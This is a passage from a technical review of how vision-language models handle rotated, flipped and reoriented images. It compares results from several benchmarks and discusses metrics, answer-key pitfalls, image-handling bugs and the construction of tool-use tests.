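| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.3 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 19.5 | 20.1 |
| CodeVision-7B | 39.1 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 29.0 |

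Guo and colleagues made CodeVision-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write and run image-editing code, so its scores reflect any attempts it makes to straighten the image. The other models in the tables date from 2024 or 2025, and there appear to be no published scores on these suites for models released in 2026.

GPT-4o reads text about equally well in images rotated 90° and 270°, scoring 61.9 and 63.7. The images differ from those in RotBench, but this result is consistent with the view that GPT-4o's uneven scores there came from a tendency to choose one label, not from one rotation being harder for it to perceive.

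### Why vertical flips hurt most

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models besides their own three, and ten of the twelve had their lowest OCRBench score on vertically flipped images. A vertical flip is a horizontal flip plus a half turn, each of which also lowers scores on its own. GPT-4o kept 56% of its upright score after a half turn and 58% after a horizontal flip. If the two losses were independent, it would keep about 32% after a vertical flip and score 27, but it scored only 12.9.

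A vertically flipped line still runs from left to right, while a horizontal flip and a half turn both reverse it, so the order of the letters can't be the reason. But a vertical flip does change the letters themselves, and it turns some into other letters. For example, "bob" becomes "pop", and a model that reports "pop" gets no credit even though it has read the visible shapes correctly.

Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty comes from the letters. When a string still looked like normal text after a half turn, all nine models in their study read the turned version about as well as the original, with differences of at most 1.5 points.

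Rarity in the training data may explain the rest. Upside-down pages and mirrored shop signs turn up in ordinary photographs, but vertically flipped text rarely appears except in reflections in water. This is a guess, as nobody has counted such images in these models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro also doesn't fit the pattern, and the paper doesn't explain why. It scored slightly higher on vertically flipped text than on horizontally flipped text (41.3 versus 39.4), and much higher on vertically flipped charts (58.2 versus 45.6).

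*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found the same order with much smaller drops on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It applied 49 kinds of image alteration to two question sets, MMBench (general perception) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level problems with ten answer options). Across nine open models, a vertical flip lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro, while a horizontal flip lowered them by 6.9 and 3.6. On MMBench, the vertical flip lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their highest strength, including heavy noise and JPEG compression. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models depend strongly on image orientation. They also single out the InternVL3.5 family as sensitive to flips, and the larger InternVL models in Guo and colleagues' table are among the weakest on flipped text.

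### Do charts really suffer less?

The vertical flip lowers GPT-4o's score by 70.2 points on text and 25.0 points on charts. But GPT-4o answered only half of the chart questions correctly when the images were upright, so its chart score could not fall as far. As a share of the upright score, the loss is 84% on text and 50% on charts.

Some of the remaining gap comes from questions that a model can get right without reading the chart. ChartQAPro has 244 true-or-false questions and 214 questions with four options. Random guessing would get about 122 and 54 of these right, or 9% of the whole set. If 9 points of every score come from guessing, GPT-4o falls from 41.3 points above the guessing level to 16.3, a loss of 61%, which is still well below the 84% for text. Some questions also come with a paragraph of text that contains the answer. Others are unanswerable by design, so a model that can't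 read the chart and reports that the answer is missing could be right by accident. Masry and colleagues included these questions to make the set more realistic, but the questions also make it less sensitive to damage to the image.

In all seven of the standard Qwen models that Guo and colleagues tested, a 90° rotation reduces chart scores by a larger percentage than text scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, loses 37% of its chart score and 19% of its text score. The claim that charts suffer less therefore doesn't hold for every model at quarter turns. A sideways chart has its axes swapped and its columns lying flat, which may impair these models more than sideways letters do.

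A line that rises from left to right appears to fall after a horizontal or vertical flip, but still appears to rise after a half turn. The axis labels move with the line, so the correct answer to "Did sales go up?" doesn't change. A model that judges the trend only by the line's shape will answer incorrectly on both flipped versions but correctly after a half turn. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower on charts with either flip than with the half turn. Difficulty reading mirrored labels could produce the same pattern, however, and the published totals aren't detailed enough to separate the two causes.

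### Four measures of the same loss

Let *U* be the score on the canonical views and *T* the score on one transformed copy. The absolute drop is *U* − *T*, in points. The relative drop is (*U* − *T*) ÷ *U*, the share of *U* that the model loses. The worst-case score is the lowest *T* over all the transformations. The last measure is accuracy on the transformed copies of items that the model solved upright, which requires results for each question.

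For GPT-4o on OCRBench, the worst-case score is 12.9, and the other measures come out as follows:

| | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Accuracy on items solved upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 21.2 | 26% | 54% to 74% |
| 180° | 36.5 | 44% | 36% to 56% |
| 270° | 19.4 | 23% | 56% to 77% |
| Horizontal flip | 35.0 | 42% | 38% to 58% |
| Vertical flip | 70.2 | 84% | 0% to 16% |

The last column contains ranges because the paper gives only totals. At 90°, GPT-4o solved 83.1% of the items upright and 61.9% sideways. The overlap between these two groups must be at least 83.1 + 61.9 − 100 = 45.0% of all items and at most 61.9%. Dividing 45.0 and 61.9 by 83.1 gives the range.

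On vertically flipped charts, GPT-4o and Thyme, a smaller model that writes code, both lose about half of their upright score. GPT-4o drops 25.0 points and Thyme drops 15.9 (from 30.3 to 14.4). Thyme's absolute drop is smaller because its upright score is lower.

The relative drop corrects for a model's original score, but it can still favour the less useful model. On ChartQAPro at 90°, Qwen3-VL-235B loses 21% of its original score and GPT-4o loses 19%. But Qwen3-VL-235B answers more questions about the rotated charts correctly, 45.0% against 40.9%, so it is the better choice for reading sideways charts. Scores on transformed images should therefore always appear next to the drops.

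Guo and colleagues write that rotations and flips can reduce performance "by up to 80%", but they don't say whether they mean points or a share of the score on upright images. Their table shows larger losses under either interpretation. The vertical flip lowers InternVL3.5-241B's score by 82.9 points, and the horizontal flip lowers the smaller InternVL3.5-30B's score by 93%, from 88.7 to 5.9.

A worst-case score shows failures that an average hides. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B have nearly the same mean over the five transformed copies of OCRBench, but their worst-case scores are 39.4 and 23.8. On the eye charts of Wasif and colleagues, Claude's average in fast mode hid a score of zero on the "up" chart. However, a single transformation determines the worst-case score. If that transformation is the vertical flip, the score reflects a situation that few users will encounter. A builder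 who knows how often each orientation occurs can also publish a weighted average.

A stricter metric counts an item as solved only if the model answers it correctly in every orientation. The published totals aren't enough to calculate this score, but it can't be higher than the worst-case score, so for GPT-4o it is at most 12.9.

Accuracy on items the model solved upright most closely reflects what a user experiences when a question that used to work stops working. Total accuracy hides these losses because gains offset them. If a model newly fails 15% of all items and newly solves 10%, its total accuracy drops by only 5 points. Such changes in answers are common. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied several mild alterations, including rotation and overlaid text, to SEEDBench, a general multiple-choice set. For 37.6% of the images, at least one alteration changed the model's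 answer.

But this measure exaggerates the damage from rotation when models guess. A model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions gets about half of them right upright, and about half of those right again in a second run, whatever the orientation. It therefore scores about 50% on the items it solved upright, even though rotation had no effect. A benchmark builder can estimate how much of the loss comes from guessing by adding a run with a trivial change, such as trimming a few pixels from the edges. The measure also isn't ideal for ranking models, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. A weak model's set contains mostly easy ones, which may be less affected by rotation.

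### Taking the image's contribution into account

Saxena and colleagues also ran each question set without any images. They call the difference between the normal score and the no-image score the visual gain. Dividing the absolute drop by the visual gain gives the share of the image's contribution that is lost when the image is altered. A value of 100% means the model does no better with the altered image than with no image.

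For the vertical flip, averaged over the nine models, the different measures disagree about which question set suffers more:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score with normal images | 88.2 | 36.0 |
| Score without images | 41.5 | 24.0 |
| Absolute drop | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Relative drop | 12% | 12% |
| Drop as a share of visual gain | 22% | 35% |

MMBench loses more than twice as many points as MMMU-Pro, the relative drops are equal, and MMMU-Pro loses a larger share of its visual gain, the points contributed by the image. The last measure is the most informative when questions can be partly answered from their wording, but it becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and its average loss on this measure over all 133 alteration settings was −6.8%, which would imply that altering the images helped. Guo and colleagues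 don't report no-image scores for ChartQAPro, so the 9% from guessing is the best available estimate of its no-image score, and is probably too low.

### The upright score inside the average

Guo and colleagues give an "Avg" column for each suite, which is the mean of the upright score and the five transformed scores. For GPT-4o on OCRBench, this average is 52.7, while the mean of the five transformed scores alone is 46.6. Subtracting the published average from the upright score therefore gives a drop of 30.4 points instead of 36.5, and this method always understates the average drop by a sixth.

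Including upright images in the average also understates the gain from training. The paper reports that CodeVision-7B averages 73.4 on the transformed OCRBench, 17.4 points above its base model. Both averages include the upright score, which is almost the same for the two models (87.2 and 86.4). On the five transformed copies alone, CodeVision-7B averages 70.6 and the base model 49.9, a gain of 20.8 points. On charts, excluding the upright score raises the gain from 7.3 points to 8.4. The error makes the paper's own method look less effective here, but including an easy condition in a robustness average makes any fragile model look better.

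Another table in the paper compares versions of CodeVision-7B trained with different rewards, and has a column for each suite labelled as the 180° rotation. The figures in these columns for CodeVision-7B and the base model are identical to the 90° figures in the main table (72.3 and 70.2 on OCRBench, for example). The columns are probably mislabelled, so their numbers aren't reliable as results for upside-down images.

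### Questions whose answer depends on the frame

Suppose a question asks for the value of the leftmost bar in a chart, and the benchmark flips the chart horizontally without updating the answer key. The original rightmost bar is now leftmost, so a model that answers correctly for the image it received is marked wrong.

This favours models that straighten the image first, because they then see the original chart and their answers match the old key. Part of a tool-using model's advantage could therefore come from using the same frame of reference as the answer key rather than from seeing better. In their description of the two suites, Guo and colleagues don't mention removing such questions.

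The effect is probably too small to matter for a drop of 70 points, but it could easily account for a small one. Suppose 5% of the chart questions depended on the frame, and a model that normally scores 66.8 got all of them wrong after rotation. Its score would fall by 3.3 points, which is more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's entire drop of 3.0 points on charts rotated by 90°.

A builder can search the questions for words such as "left", "top", "above", "first" and "row", and have a person check the matches. Rows, columns and reading order are easy to overlook because they don't sound like directions. "Clockwise" is a special case, since a rotation leaves it unchanged and a flip reverses it. The builder can then drop these questions, add a phrase such as "when the chart is upright", or write a new answer for each version. For answers that are themselves directions, the new ones follow from this table:

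| Original direction | 90° counter-clockwise | 180° | 270° counter-clockwise | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | bottom | right | top | right | left |
| right | top | left | bottom | left | right |
| top | left | bottom | right | top | bottom |
| bottom | right | top | left | bottom | top |

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) sorted questions by whether rotating the image should affect the answer. One of their examples is "Is the squirrel climbing up?" They tilted images by only 30°, and a squirrel climbing straight up would still appear to be climbing at that angle. After a half turn it would appear to be heading down, so whether rotation should affect the answer can depend on the angle.

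Wang and colleagues wrote separate answers for the two views of each of their reversible web images, and two annotators checked that the question and answer fitted each view. All nine models scored 12 to 19 points lower on the turned views. This loss can't come from answers that fit only the original view, although with 68 pictures, each one changes a model's score by about 1.5 points.

Testing people on the transformed items would reveal the remaining bad questions, including words like "bob" cropped so tightly that nobody can tell which way up they go. Guo and colleagues report a perfect human score only for *naming* transformations, and give none for the transformed OCRBench or ChartQAPro. Anyone running such a test has to decide whether people may turn the image on their screen. If so, they should score about as well as they do on upright images, and any question they miss is suspect.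 Otherwise, their score measures how hard the image is to read as it stands, which is the fairer comparison for a model without tools.

### Orientation tags, resizing and padding

Suppose a phone stores a photo with its pixels rotated 90° counter-clockwise and an orientation tag to correct them. If the benchmark script ignores the tag, the "upright" run uses a sideways image. The script's 90° rotation then produces an upside-down image, and its 270° rotation produces an upright one. All the images are usable, but their rotation labels are wrong, so the measured drop in accuracy may shrink or even become a gain.

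Pillow, a common Python image library, ignores the tag by default when opening a file, while the standard loader in OpenCV, another widely used library, applies it. Web browsers also apply it, so an annotator who inspects the images in a browser sees them upright and doesn't notice the problem. The safest procedure is to apply the tag to the pixels once, delete it, and make all six versions from the resulting file. Because right-angle rotations and flips only move pixels, a script can reverse each transformation and check that every pixel matches the original, if the files use a lossless format such as PNG.

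Even if the image files are correct, the harness can process the upright and rotated versions differently. Suppose it limits an image's width to 1,000 pixels but not its height. A 1500×1000 chart then shrinks by a third when upright and not at all when sideways, so the rotated version has larger letters. Limiting the longer side instead avoids this.

Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that resizing deserves more attention than file compression. At their strongest settings, JPEG compression lowered MMBench scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models, whereas upsampling lowered individual models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Even the mildest upsampling lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Small print may be more sensitive to compression than the general pictures in MMBench.

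Guo and colleagues don't mention orientation tags or resizing in their description of the suites. They used only right-angle rotations and flips, so they avoided the larger canvas that a 30° rotation needs. For a square image, 46% of that canvas is blank padding, and shrinking the canvas to the original image size makes every letter 27% smaller.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often such side effects change an answer. They tilted images by 30° in either direction on an enlarged canvas, and in separate runs added or removed borders of up to 16 pixels. Each change altered 8% of GPT-4o's answers on natural photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 7% of its answers after tilting and 9% after a border change on SeedBench (the same set of general questions), and 13% and 8% on documents. Other open models were much more sensitive to the tilt than to the border change. On the natural photographs,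 Phi-3.5-Vision changed 16% of its answers after tilting and 5% after a border change, and InternVL changed 12% and 5%. How much of the effect at 30° could come from the padding therefore depends on the model. These are rates of changed answers, and some of the changes will have been improvements. A test at such angles needs a control that shrinks and pads the image in the same way without turning it.

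### Results from receipts and photographed pages

At first sight, the receipt test by Goswami and colleagues contradicts the large drops on OCRBench. GPT-4o's accuracy at extracting fields fell by only 7 points, from 36.1% on upright receipts to 29.1% on the rotated set. But the rotated set covers four angles in equal numbers, and one of them is 0°, so a quarter of its receipts are upright. If these are as easy as the rest, the accuracy on receipts that are really turned is (4 × 29.1 − 36.1) ÷ 3, or about 27%. The same correction for the other models, next to their losses over the three rotations of OCRBench, gives:

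| | Upright receipts | Rotated set as published | Turned receipts only (estimate) | Relative drop on receipts | Relative drop on OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 26% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 34% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 8% | 23% to 31%, depending on size |

Rotation lowers GPT-4o's score by a similar share in both studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on receipts than on OCRBench, while Qwen2.5-VL does much better on receipts. A single figure for a model's robustness to rotation would therefore mean little unless the task is also given.

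Because a quarter of the rotated set is upright, a model can fail on every turned image and still score above zero. The text-reading program docTR scored 64.5% on upright receipts and 15.6% on the rotated set. Success on the upright quarter alone would give about 16.1%, so docTR evidently read almost nothing on the turned receipts.

Finding a total on a rotated receipt is apparently much easier for a model than transcribing a rotated page. The document model Nanonets-OCR-s's score on the receipts fell only from 72.2% to 64.3%. When it had to transcribe whole synthetic pages, again with a quarter of them upright, its word-level error rose from 2.6 to 44.1.

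Goswami and colleagues then used a separate classifier to detect the receipts' rotation and turned them back upright. GPT-4o recovered to 35.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.7% and Qwen2.5-VL to 72.3%, all close to their upright scores. This rules out damage to the files as the main cause of the drops. Anyone building a benchmark can run the same check without a classifier, because they already know the rotation angles.

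Newer models have been given a related test, but not this one. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed or displayed 1,355 document pages and captured each in five ways, including flat scans and photographs taken at a slant. GPT-5.2 scored 84.4 on the scans and 75.0 on the slanted photographs, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.5 on both, so some recent models handle pages photographed at an angle well. The benchmark does not measure performance on sideways or upside-down pages, because Cui and colleagues treated accidental 90° and 180° turns as the photographer's mistakes and corrected them before testing.

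## Testing the orientation of objects and viewpoints

The tests described so far rotate or flip the whole picture. A benchmark builder can also turn a single object, or leave the objects in place and move the camera. The same question can have a different answer in each case.

### One chair, four half turns

Imagine a photo of a chair seen from the side. It faces left, towards a lamp on the left of the picture. A half turn can change the scene in four ways:

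| What makes the half turn | Chair looks | Chair points | Lamp is | Chair faces the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photo) | upright | left | left of the chair | yes |
| The whole picture | upside down | right | right of the chair | yes |
| The chair, like a sticker on the picture | upside down | right | left of the chair | no |
| The chair, standing on the floor | upright | right | left of the chair | no |
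| The camera, to the far side of the room | upright | right | right of the chair | yes |

The chair points right after each kind of half turn, so a question about its direction alone can't show which change a model can follow. The benchmark's builder also has to ask about the lamp, or about whether the chair is upright.

The effect of a quarter turn depends on what is turned. If the picture turns 90° counter-clockwise, the chair points to the bottom edge. If the chair turns 90° counter-clockwise on the floor, as seen from above, it faces the camera. It also faces the camera if the chair stays still and the camera moves a quarter circle clockwise, to the lamp's side. The last two changes give the same view of the chair, and on a blank background with even lighting the two images would be identical. Only the lamp, the floor or the shadows show whether the chair or the camera moved.

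A question that doesn't specify the frame of reference can have two correct answers. For example, a lamp may be to the left of a chair from the photographer's viewpoint, but in front of it relative to the direction the chair faces.

### V2R-Bench: turning an object like a sticker

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced V2R-Bench, which varies an object's position, size, rotation and background. Its 428,000 images include altered versions of existing benchmarks and two simple tasks: naming an object (90 classes) and saying which of eight directions an arrow points. Each object gets a single rotation angle between 0° and 360°, which apparently corresponds to the sticker row of the table.

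GPT-4o did best of the 21 models, naming 29.8% of the rotated objects and reading 77.2% of the arrows correctly. Unexpectedly, models did better near the edges of the image than in the middle. Qwen2-VL, for example, read 39.4% of the arrows correctly in the middle and 44.1% elsewhere. For LLaVA, accuracy fell as the object shrank and levelled off once the object covered about 1% of the image.

Fan and colleagues report a robustness score as well as accuracy. The score combines the steadiness of a model's accuracy, the similarity of its outputs, and ratings by a language model. Steadiness is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variations, so a model that is always wrong gets the maximum steadiness score. Phi3-Vision and GPT-4o both have robustness scores of 100, although Phi3-Vision named only 1.8% of the rotated objects correctly, barely above the 1.1% expected from guessing.

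The accuracy table has other problems. For 13 of the 21 models, the scores under changes of rotation and changes of background are identical to the decimal on both tasks, which is very unlikely if they were measured independently. LLaVA 1.5 is listed as reading 39.9% of the arrows across all positions, but another table gives it 15.3% in the middle and 18.0% elsewhere. The main table also has no scores for unaltered objects, so readers can't use it to calculate how much accuracy drops when objects are altered.

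To find where the errors arise, Fan and colleagues examined the parts of the models separately. Between the vision encoder and the language model, a projector converts the visual features into a form the language model can use. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the arrow's direction from the features before and after the projector:

| Probe accuracy on arrows | Before the projector | After the projector |
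|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 82.6% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 91.2% | 20.7% |
| InternVL | 96.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that poor alignment between vision and language is the main bottleneck. That fits the first three models but not Qwen2-VL, which read only 42.7% of the rotated arrows correctly although the probe could read all of them from the features after the projector. Its errors must arise later, when the language model uses those features. The language models had trouble with spatial tasks even without images. Given a scene laid out as a grid of text, none of the six tested gave an object's coordinates correctly more than 6% of the time.

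Fan and colleagues also blame the architecture rather than the training data, because more varied data helped only a little. But they think the gain was small because they had too little of that data, so the experiment can't rule out data as the cause.

Other researchers suspect the vision encoder, because it is trained to match images to captions rather than to represent geometry. The arrow results count against this explanation for simple shapes, but a chair's direction in three dimensions may be harder to encode than an arrow's. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tests the explanation in a controlled experiment that measures how much information about rotation the encoder's features retain.

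### DORI: coarse and fine questions

V2R-Bench's arrows are flat. DORI, the benchmark that Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) present in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, covers objects in three dimensions, with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images from 14 sources. It has seven tasks in four dimensions, each with a coarse and a fine level. These are examples from each dimension:

| Dimension | Coarse question | Fine question |
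|---|---|---|
| Frontal alignment | Does the object face the camera? | How far is its front turned from the camera? |
| Rotational transformation | Which way is the shorter turn to face the camera? | How many degrees clockwise is that position? |
| Relative orientation | Do the two objects face each other? | How far must one turn to face the other? |
| Canonical orientation | Is the picture the right way up? | Which rotation, flip or both would restore it? |

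For the chair facing left, the shorter turn towards the camera is counter-clockwise, and the fine-grained answer is 270° clockwise. The fourth dimension concerns the whole picture and includes combined rotations and flips, which Guo and colleagues' suites leave out.

The paper exists in two versions. The later one covers 26 models, and its best scores are 64.2% on coarse questions and 42.9% on fine ones. These probably belong to different models, as GPT-5-mini scored 42.9% on fine questions but only 56.1% on coarse ones. Part of the gap between the levels comes from guessing, which would give 25.7% on the coarse questions and 16.5% on the fine ones. A standard correction is

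corrected score = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate),

which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Applied to the later scores, it gives:

| | Coarse | Fine | Gap in points | Coarse, corrected | Fine, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 56.1% | 42.9% | 13.2 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 34.5% | 14.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
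| GPT-4.1 | 50.6% | 33.8% | 16.8 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 28.5% | 25.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Tasnim and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models sort orientations into categories instead of working out angles. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash support this interpretation much better than those for GPT-5-mini.

Scores vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 75.8% on whether an object faces the camera, but only 9.2% on whether two objects face each other, below the 15.0% expected from guessing. On fine-grained questions about rotations around more than one axis, it scored 8.6%, compared with 6.6% for guessing.

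The earlier version, from March 2026, covers 24 models and reports best scores of 54.2% and 45.0%. The largest change is in the coarse canonical task, which asks whether a picture is the right way up. Six closed models scored between 5% and 22% on it in March and between 78% and 93% in the later version. Guessing would give 34.8%, so the March scores probably came from a fault in the answer key or the answer-extraction software. Tasnim and colleagues concluded in March that canonical orientation was unsolved under every intervention they tried, but in the later version they report that some models improve on the coarse questions.

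GPT-4o's overall scores on DORI changed from 19.0% and 45.0% to 49.0% and 34.5%. The old 19.0% is the same as its March score on the canonical task alone, so someone may have copied that number into the column for averages. Anyone quoting DORI should use the later figures and check which version a secondary source used.

### SpinBench: steps towards another viewpoint

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests perspective taking, the ability to work out how a scene looks from another viewpoint. It divides this ability into seven groups of tasks, with 51 subtasks and 2,739 questions. In the simpler groups, a model has to recognise the same object from different sides, describe where two objects are in one image, and say how an object moved or turned between two images. In harder groups, it has to pick out a particular view of an object or predict how the object will look after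 a given turn. The last group involves whole scenes with several objects, seen from another side. All turns and camera movements are horizontal.

Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models and report Cohen's kappa, which here is the corrected score defined above. A negative kappa means a model did worse than guessing.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out among four images | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
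| Say which object is left or right in one image | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Say which way a car turned | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Say which way a household object turned | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.93 |
| Pick the view of a car after a given turn | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pick the view of a scene from another side | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The models recognise objects and read positions about as well as people, but fall far behind on tasks that involve rotation. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy of the models, 78.5%, compared with 91.2% for people. Image size doesn't seem to cause the gaps. Zhang and colleagues shrank the images to at most 256 pixels, but using the full-size versions didn't consistently improve results.

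One set of questions tests reasoning separately from seeing by describing the original scene in the prompt. For example, a model might be told that the clamp is in front of the marker, then asked which looks closer from behind. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 on questions about the view from behind, but −0.12 on similar questions about the view from the left or right. The answer from behind is always the opposite of the stated relation, so a model can succeed by swapping the words, whereas from the side, nearer and farther become left and right, and the model has to work out the geometry. The view from behind is therefore a poor test of perspective taking when the prompt states the relation.

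The consistency checks use pairs of equivalent questions about the same image, such as "Which object is on the left?" and "Which object is on the right?" A model is consistent on a pair if it gets both right or both wrong. GPT-5 scored 97.1%, and the lowest score was 11.1%. Random guessing between two options would be consistent half the time, so the lowest score suggests a fixed preference for one answer. As on the eye charts, a consistent model can still be wrong, for example by confusing left and right every time.

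### Frames of reference

SpinBench also tests whether a model can switch perspectives. It shows a person before and after a head turn and asks which way the head turned, from either the viewer's perspective or the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97% of questions correctly from the viewer's perspective (kappa 0.94) but only 17% from the person's (kappa −0.66), so it evidently gave the viewer's answer nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are strongly biased towards the viewer's perspective, and Fan, Yin and Li (2026) likewise report in *OrientSAM* that models often rely on camera-centred cues.

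But the bias depends on the question. When asked to pick the picture showing the left or right side of a face, Gemini scored 0.37 if the prompt defined the sides from the person's perspective and −0.72 if it defined them from the viewer's. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also scored lower with the viewer's perspective. "The left side of a face" usually means the person's own left, and the models may have followed this usage even when the prompt defined it differently.

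People also had trouble with the head-turning questions, scoring only 0.25 for the viewer's perspective, or about 63% correct, and 0.61 for the person's own. This difficulty isn't visible in their overall score of 91.2%, so benchmark builders should publish human scores for every task, not just an average.

### Renderings and answer options

Rendering gives benchmark designers exact angles and control over the background. But DORI uses only renderings for its questions about rotation around several axes and only photographs for its canonical questions, so a difference between those two scores could come from the task or from the images. In the later version of DORI, models do better overall on simulated images than on natural ones, although their ranking is much the same on both. SpinBench has a similar problem, since its scenes with several objects are all synthetic but its cars and faces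 are photographs.

The choice of object also matters. In DORI, models did better on people and animals than on furniture, perhaps because a face shows which side is the front. Zhang and colleagues excluded highly symmetrical household objects, while Tasnim and colleagues kept objects without a clear front and made "Cannot be determined" the correct answer for them.

Multiple-choice options can also reduce the precision a question requires. One DORI question about how far an object is turned from the camera offers 0° to 15°, 65° to 95° and 135° to 180°, along with "Cannot be determined". A model that can only distinguish between objects facing the camera, sideways or away can pick the right range without estimating an angle. A stricter test would offer closer angles, such as 60°, 75° and 90°. OR-Bench, from *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), tests object rotation at several controlled levels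 of angular detail.

The number of options also affects the comparison with humans. Tasnim and colleagues gave their 14 experts only three options per question: the right answer, one wrong answer and "Cannot be determined". Subtracting a model's score on the full benchmark from the experts' score would therefore exaggerate the gap.

### Whether the scores predict performance on rotated pictures

No published study appears to test whether models that do well on object or viewpoint tasks also do well on rotated pictures. Zhang and colleagues found only weak correlations between SpinBench and earlier spatial benchmarks, but those comparisons don't establish how performance on SpinBench relates to performance on rotated pictures. Wang and colleagues discuss RotBench and SpinBench together as related work but don't compare their scores.

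The existing results are mixed. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o rank in that order on SpinBench and also by their summed sideways scores on RotBench. But three models are too few to establish a link, the RotBench differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a generally stronger model would tend to lead on both benchmarks. By contrast, the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model ranks fifth on SpinBench, but the InternVL3.5 family handled flipped images poorly in the tests by Guo and colleagues and by Saxena and colleagues.

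DORI contains both kinds of task, and the later scores show that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on whether a picture was the right way up but averaged about 43% on the other six coarse tasks. To test properly for a link, researchers would need to give many models versions of the same scenes in which only the picture, the object or the camera is turned. They would also need the models' scores on the unaltered scenes to separate a shared skill with rotation from general ability.

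## Building tasks that need more than one image tool

Many tests of thinking with images use V* and HR-Bench, two benchmarks that ask about small details in high-resolution pictures. A model can answer by finding the detail and cropping around it, so these benchmarks test little beyond cropping. Guo and colleagues complain that tools often add only 2–5% accuracy on them, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match the result. V* has 191 questions (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*), so a 2–5% gain on it is about four to ten questions.

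Other published scores support the complaint. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* compares two models that write code to edit images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, first as released and then with a prompt that forbids code. The last row shows a control model trained on similar questions without any tool calls.

| | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme, with code | 82.7 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
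| Thyme, without code | 83.8 | 78.5 | 72.3 |
| DeepEyesV2, with code | 82.2 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| DeepEyesV2, without code | 80.6 | 74.8 | 71.1 |
| Control model without tools | 83.2 | 77.3 | 72.5 |

DeepEyesV2 gains 1.2 to 1.6 points from its tools, while Thyme does slightly better without its tools on two of the three tests. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that an agent trained and tested without cropping reached 58.1%, only 1.1% below an otherwise identical agent that could crop. The second agent had largely stopped cropping by the end, so even that small difference probably came from what it learned during training.

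Differences between harnesses can be as large as these gains. Guo and colleagues report 74.6 on V* for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and *With Tools or Because of Tools?* reports 78.5 for what appears to be the same model.

These results suggest that models can answer most V* questions from the full image, though cropping can still be useful. Measuring tool use requires questions that models can't answer from the full image alone. Guo and colleagues tried to create such questions by combining tiny text with the wrong orientation.

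### Constructing MVToolBench

Guo and colleagues started from HierText, a dataset of images labeled with the position and wording of their words, lines and paragraphs. They calculated the share of the image that each piece of text covers and kept only the smallest pieces. For questions about single words, the word could cover at most 0.01% of the image. In a 1600×1200 image, this is 192 pixels, the area of a word 24 pixels wide and 8 high, which leaves a five-letter word fewer than five pixels of width per letter.

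A program then wrote questions from the annotations. Some ask for the text itself, such as "What does the line beginning with 'Busy' say?" Others ask for information from a particular paragraph, or for the number of times a letter appears in it. The questions never mention a position such as "on the left", because Guo and colleagues wanted the model to find the text unaided. Leaving out positions also keeps the answers correct when the image is rotated, since the line beginning with "Busy" is the same line in every orientation.

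The approach needs a check for duplicates, because an image with two lines beginning with "Busy" has two correct answers. Guo and colleagues don't mention such a check. Letter counting also adds a difficulty unrelated to images, because a model can transcribe a paragraph perfectly and still miscount. A builder who wants to test only the image operations should ask for the text itself instead of a letter count.

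In the last step, Guo and colleagues applied one of the three right-angle rotations or two flips to each image, with all five used equally often. The model therefore has to use more than one tool, one to correct the orientation and another to enlarge the text.

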